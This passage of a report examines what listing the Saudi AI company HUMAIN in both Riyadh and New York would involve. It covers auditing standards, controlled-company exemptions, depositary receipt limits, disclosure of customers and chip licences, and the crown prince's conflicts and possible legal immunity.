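The audit could cause more trouble. For an American listing, HUMAIN's auditor must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American body that inspects auditors, and follow its standards. If the auditor audits the 2026 accounts only under the standards used in Saudi Arabia, some of the work may have to be redone. HUMAIN therefore has a good reason to decide how serious it is about New York in early 2027, while that audit is under way. The SEC may also want separate audited accounts for any large business that Aramco transferred.

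#### Companies with a controlling owner

Nasdaq normally requires most of a company's directors to be independent, meaning they have no close ties to the company or its managers. It also requires independent directors to oversee executives' pay and choose new board members. A "controlled company", in which one shareholder or group has more than half the votes for directors, is exempt from these requirements.

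PIF's 51% stake would make HUMAIN a controlled company. If new shares took PIF below half, HUMAIN would keep that status only if PIF and Aramco publicly declared that they were acting together. Even without that declaration, Nasdaq lets most foreign companies follow their home country's rules on boards, as long as they explain the differences. HUMAIN would still need an audit committee that met the SEC's independence rules.

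These exemptions would make it easier for the crown prince and PIF to keep control of the board after a listing. They would also leave small shareholders with less protection, so some funds might pay less for the shares. The SEC began reviewing which foreign companies should receive special treatment in June 2025 and could tighten its rules before HUMAIN applies. One idea was to require more trading on a foreign exchange, a requirement HUMAIN could probably meet through trading in Riyadh.

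### One company, two exchanges

A Saudi company can list in New York through depositary receipts, which are certificates that represent its shares. The Capital Market Authority's *Instructions on Issuing Depositary Receipts Out of the Kingdom* (2020, amended January 2026) set out the process. HUMAIN would appoint a depositary bank to hold HUMAIN shares in an account in Riyadh and issue receipts against them. The receipts would trade on Nasdaq in dollars, while ordinary shares would trade in Riyadh in riyals.

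An investor with a Saudi brokerage account could cancel a receipt and take the share it represents, and a shareholder in Riyadh could exchange shares for receipts. HUMAIN and the bank would also have to arrange for receipt holders to vote.

The Saudi regulator limits depositary receipts to 10% of a company's shares or a third of its publicly held shares, whichever is less. With a 30% float, HUMAIN could have up to 10% of its shares in New York. With a 10% float, it could have only 3.3%, worth about $330 million if the company were worth $10 billion. Large American funds might find that too small to invest in. The regulator can waive the limit, and HUMAIN would have a strong reason to request a waiver.

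The limit could also allow American demand to keep the price of receipts in New York above that of the shares in Riyadh. Once HUMAIN reached the limit, traders could no longer buy shares in Riyadh and exchange them for receipts to sell in New York. If the receipts were cheaper than the shares, traders could still close the gap by cancelling receipts and selling the shares in Riyadh.

HUMAIN must give both markets the same information at the same time, but the two exchanges' trading hours don't overlap. Riyadh trades from Sunday to Thursday and closes before Nasdaq opens for the day. News that HUMAIN released on a Friday would affect the price in New York two days before anyone could trade in Riyadh.

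No company appears to have listed in both Riyadh and New York. The restaurant operator Americana made the Saudi Exchange's first dual listing in December 2022, when it listed in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi. That is a useful precedent for selling one company's shares in two markets, but the two cities are close together and neither exchange falls under American securities law.

HUMAIN could also put a foreign holding company on top of the business and list that company's shares in both cities, which would avoid the limit on receipts. According to Latham & Watkins' *Saudi Exchange Publishes Guidelines for Offering and Listing of Foreign Companies* (2024), a foreign company must be worth at least 4 billion riyals ($1.1 billion) to list in Riyadh and, if it lists on two exchanges, must show what value it brings to Saudi Arabia. HUMAIN could probably meet both conditions, but moving a national AI company's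 legal home abroad would be an odd choice for the Saudi government.

### What HUMAIN would have to disclose

The Saudi offer rules require a prospectus to contain everything investors need to assess a company's business, finances, management and prospects. HUMAIN has so far published almost none of this. If it also filed a prospectus in New York, it would have to make that document available in Saudi Arabia without delay, so investors in both countries would benefit from whichever rules were stricter.

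After a Main Market listing, HUMAIN would have to publish accounts within 30 days of the end of each quarter. Starting with their annual results for 2026, Main Market companies must also hold at least two public calls a year with investors and analysts, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Regular Earnings Calls Reshape Relations Between Saudi Companies and Investors* (2026). The SEC does not require quarterly accounts from most foreign companies, so the Saudi rules would determine how often HUMAIN reports its results.

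#### Customers and chips

HUMAIN's accounts would show how much revenue came from each customer that provided 10% or more of the total, though not necessarily the customer's name. HUMAIN might have to count Saudi ministries and state companies as a single customer, which would show how much it depends on the government. The accounts would also show how much rent tenants had agreed to pay in future years. Investors could then check Amin's claim that HUMAIN matches construction to customers' commitments.

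To list in New York, HUMAIN would have to file any contract on which its business substantially depended. It could black out details such as prices if they were commercially sensitive and not important to investors. Readers could still see how long a customer had committed for and whether it could leave early.

HUMAIN would also have to explain the conditions on its American chip licences. The US government may want to keep some of the security terms secret, but investors would need to know how many more chips HUMAIN could import, what might lead Washington to withdraw permission and which data centres would then stand empty. HUMAIN would probably list its work with MiniMax among these risks.

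#### The state and the crown prince

International accounting standards let state-controlled companies give less detail about their dealings with other state bodies, but the companies must still describe the important ones. The SEC asks foreign companies to disclose significant deals with their owners and related companies from the previous three years, and offers no similar exemption. An American prospectus would therefore probably contain more detail than the accounts about funding from PIF, loans from Infra and sales to Aramco.

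HUMAIN would have to tell investors that the crown prince's roles as its chairman, PIF's chairman and prime minister can conflict. As a director, he would also have to sign a declaration to the Saudi regulator, and HUMAIN would have to give the regulator a list of its directors' relatives.

Under American law, investors can sue a company's directors if its prospectus is seriously misleading. The crown prince might be immune from such a suit while he is prime minister. In 2022 an American judge dismissed a civil case against him over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi after the US government said he had immunity as head of government. HUMAIN and its other directors would not have that immunity.

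In 2018 Khalid Al-Falih, then energy minister and Aramco's chairman, said that litigation was a serious concern in the United States and that Aramco was too important to take the risk. HUMAIN is much smaller, so the government may be more willing to accept that risk. The crown prince could also hand the chairmanship to someone else before the listing. He would then no longer have a director's duties, but he would still have influence over HUMAIN through PIF.
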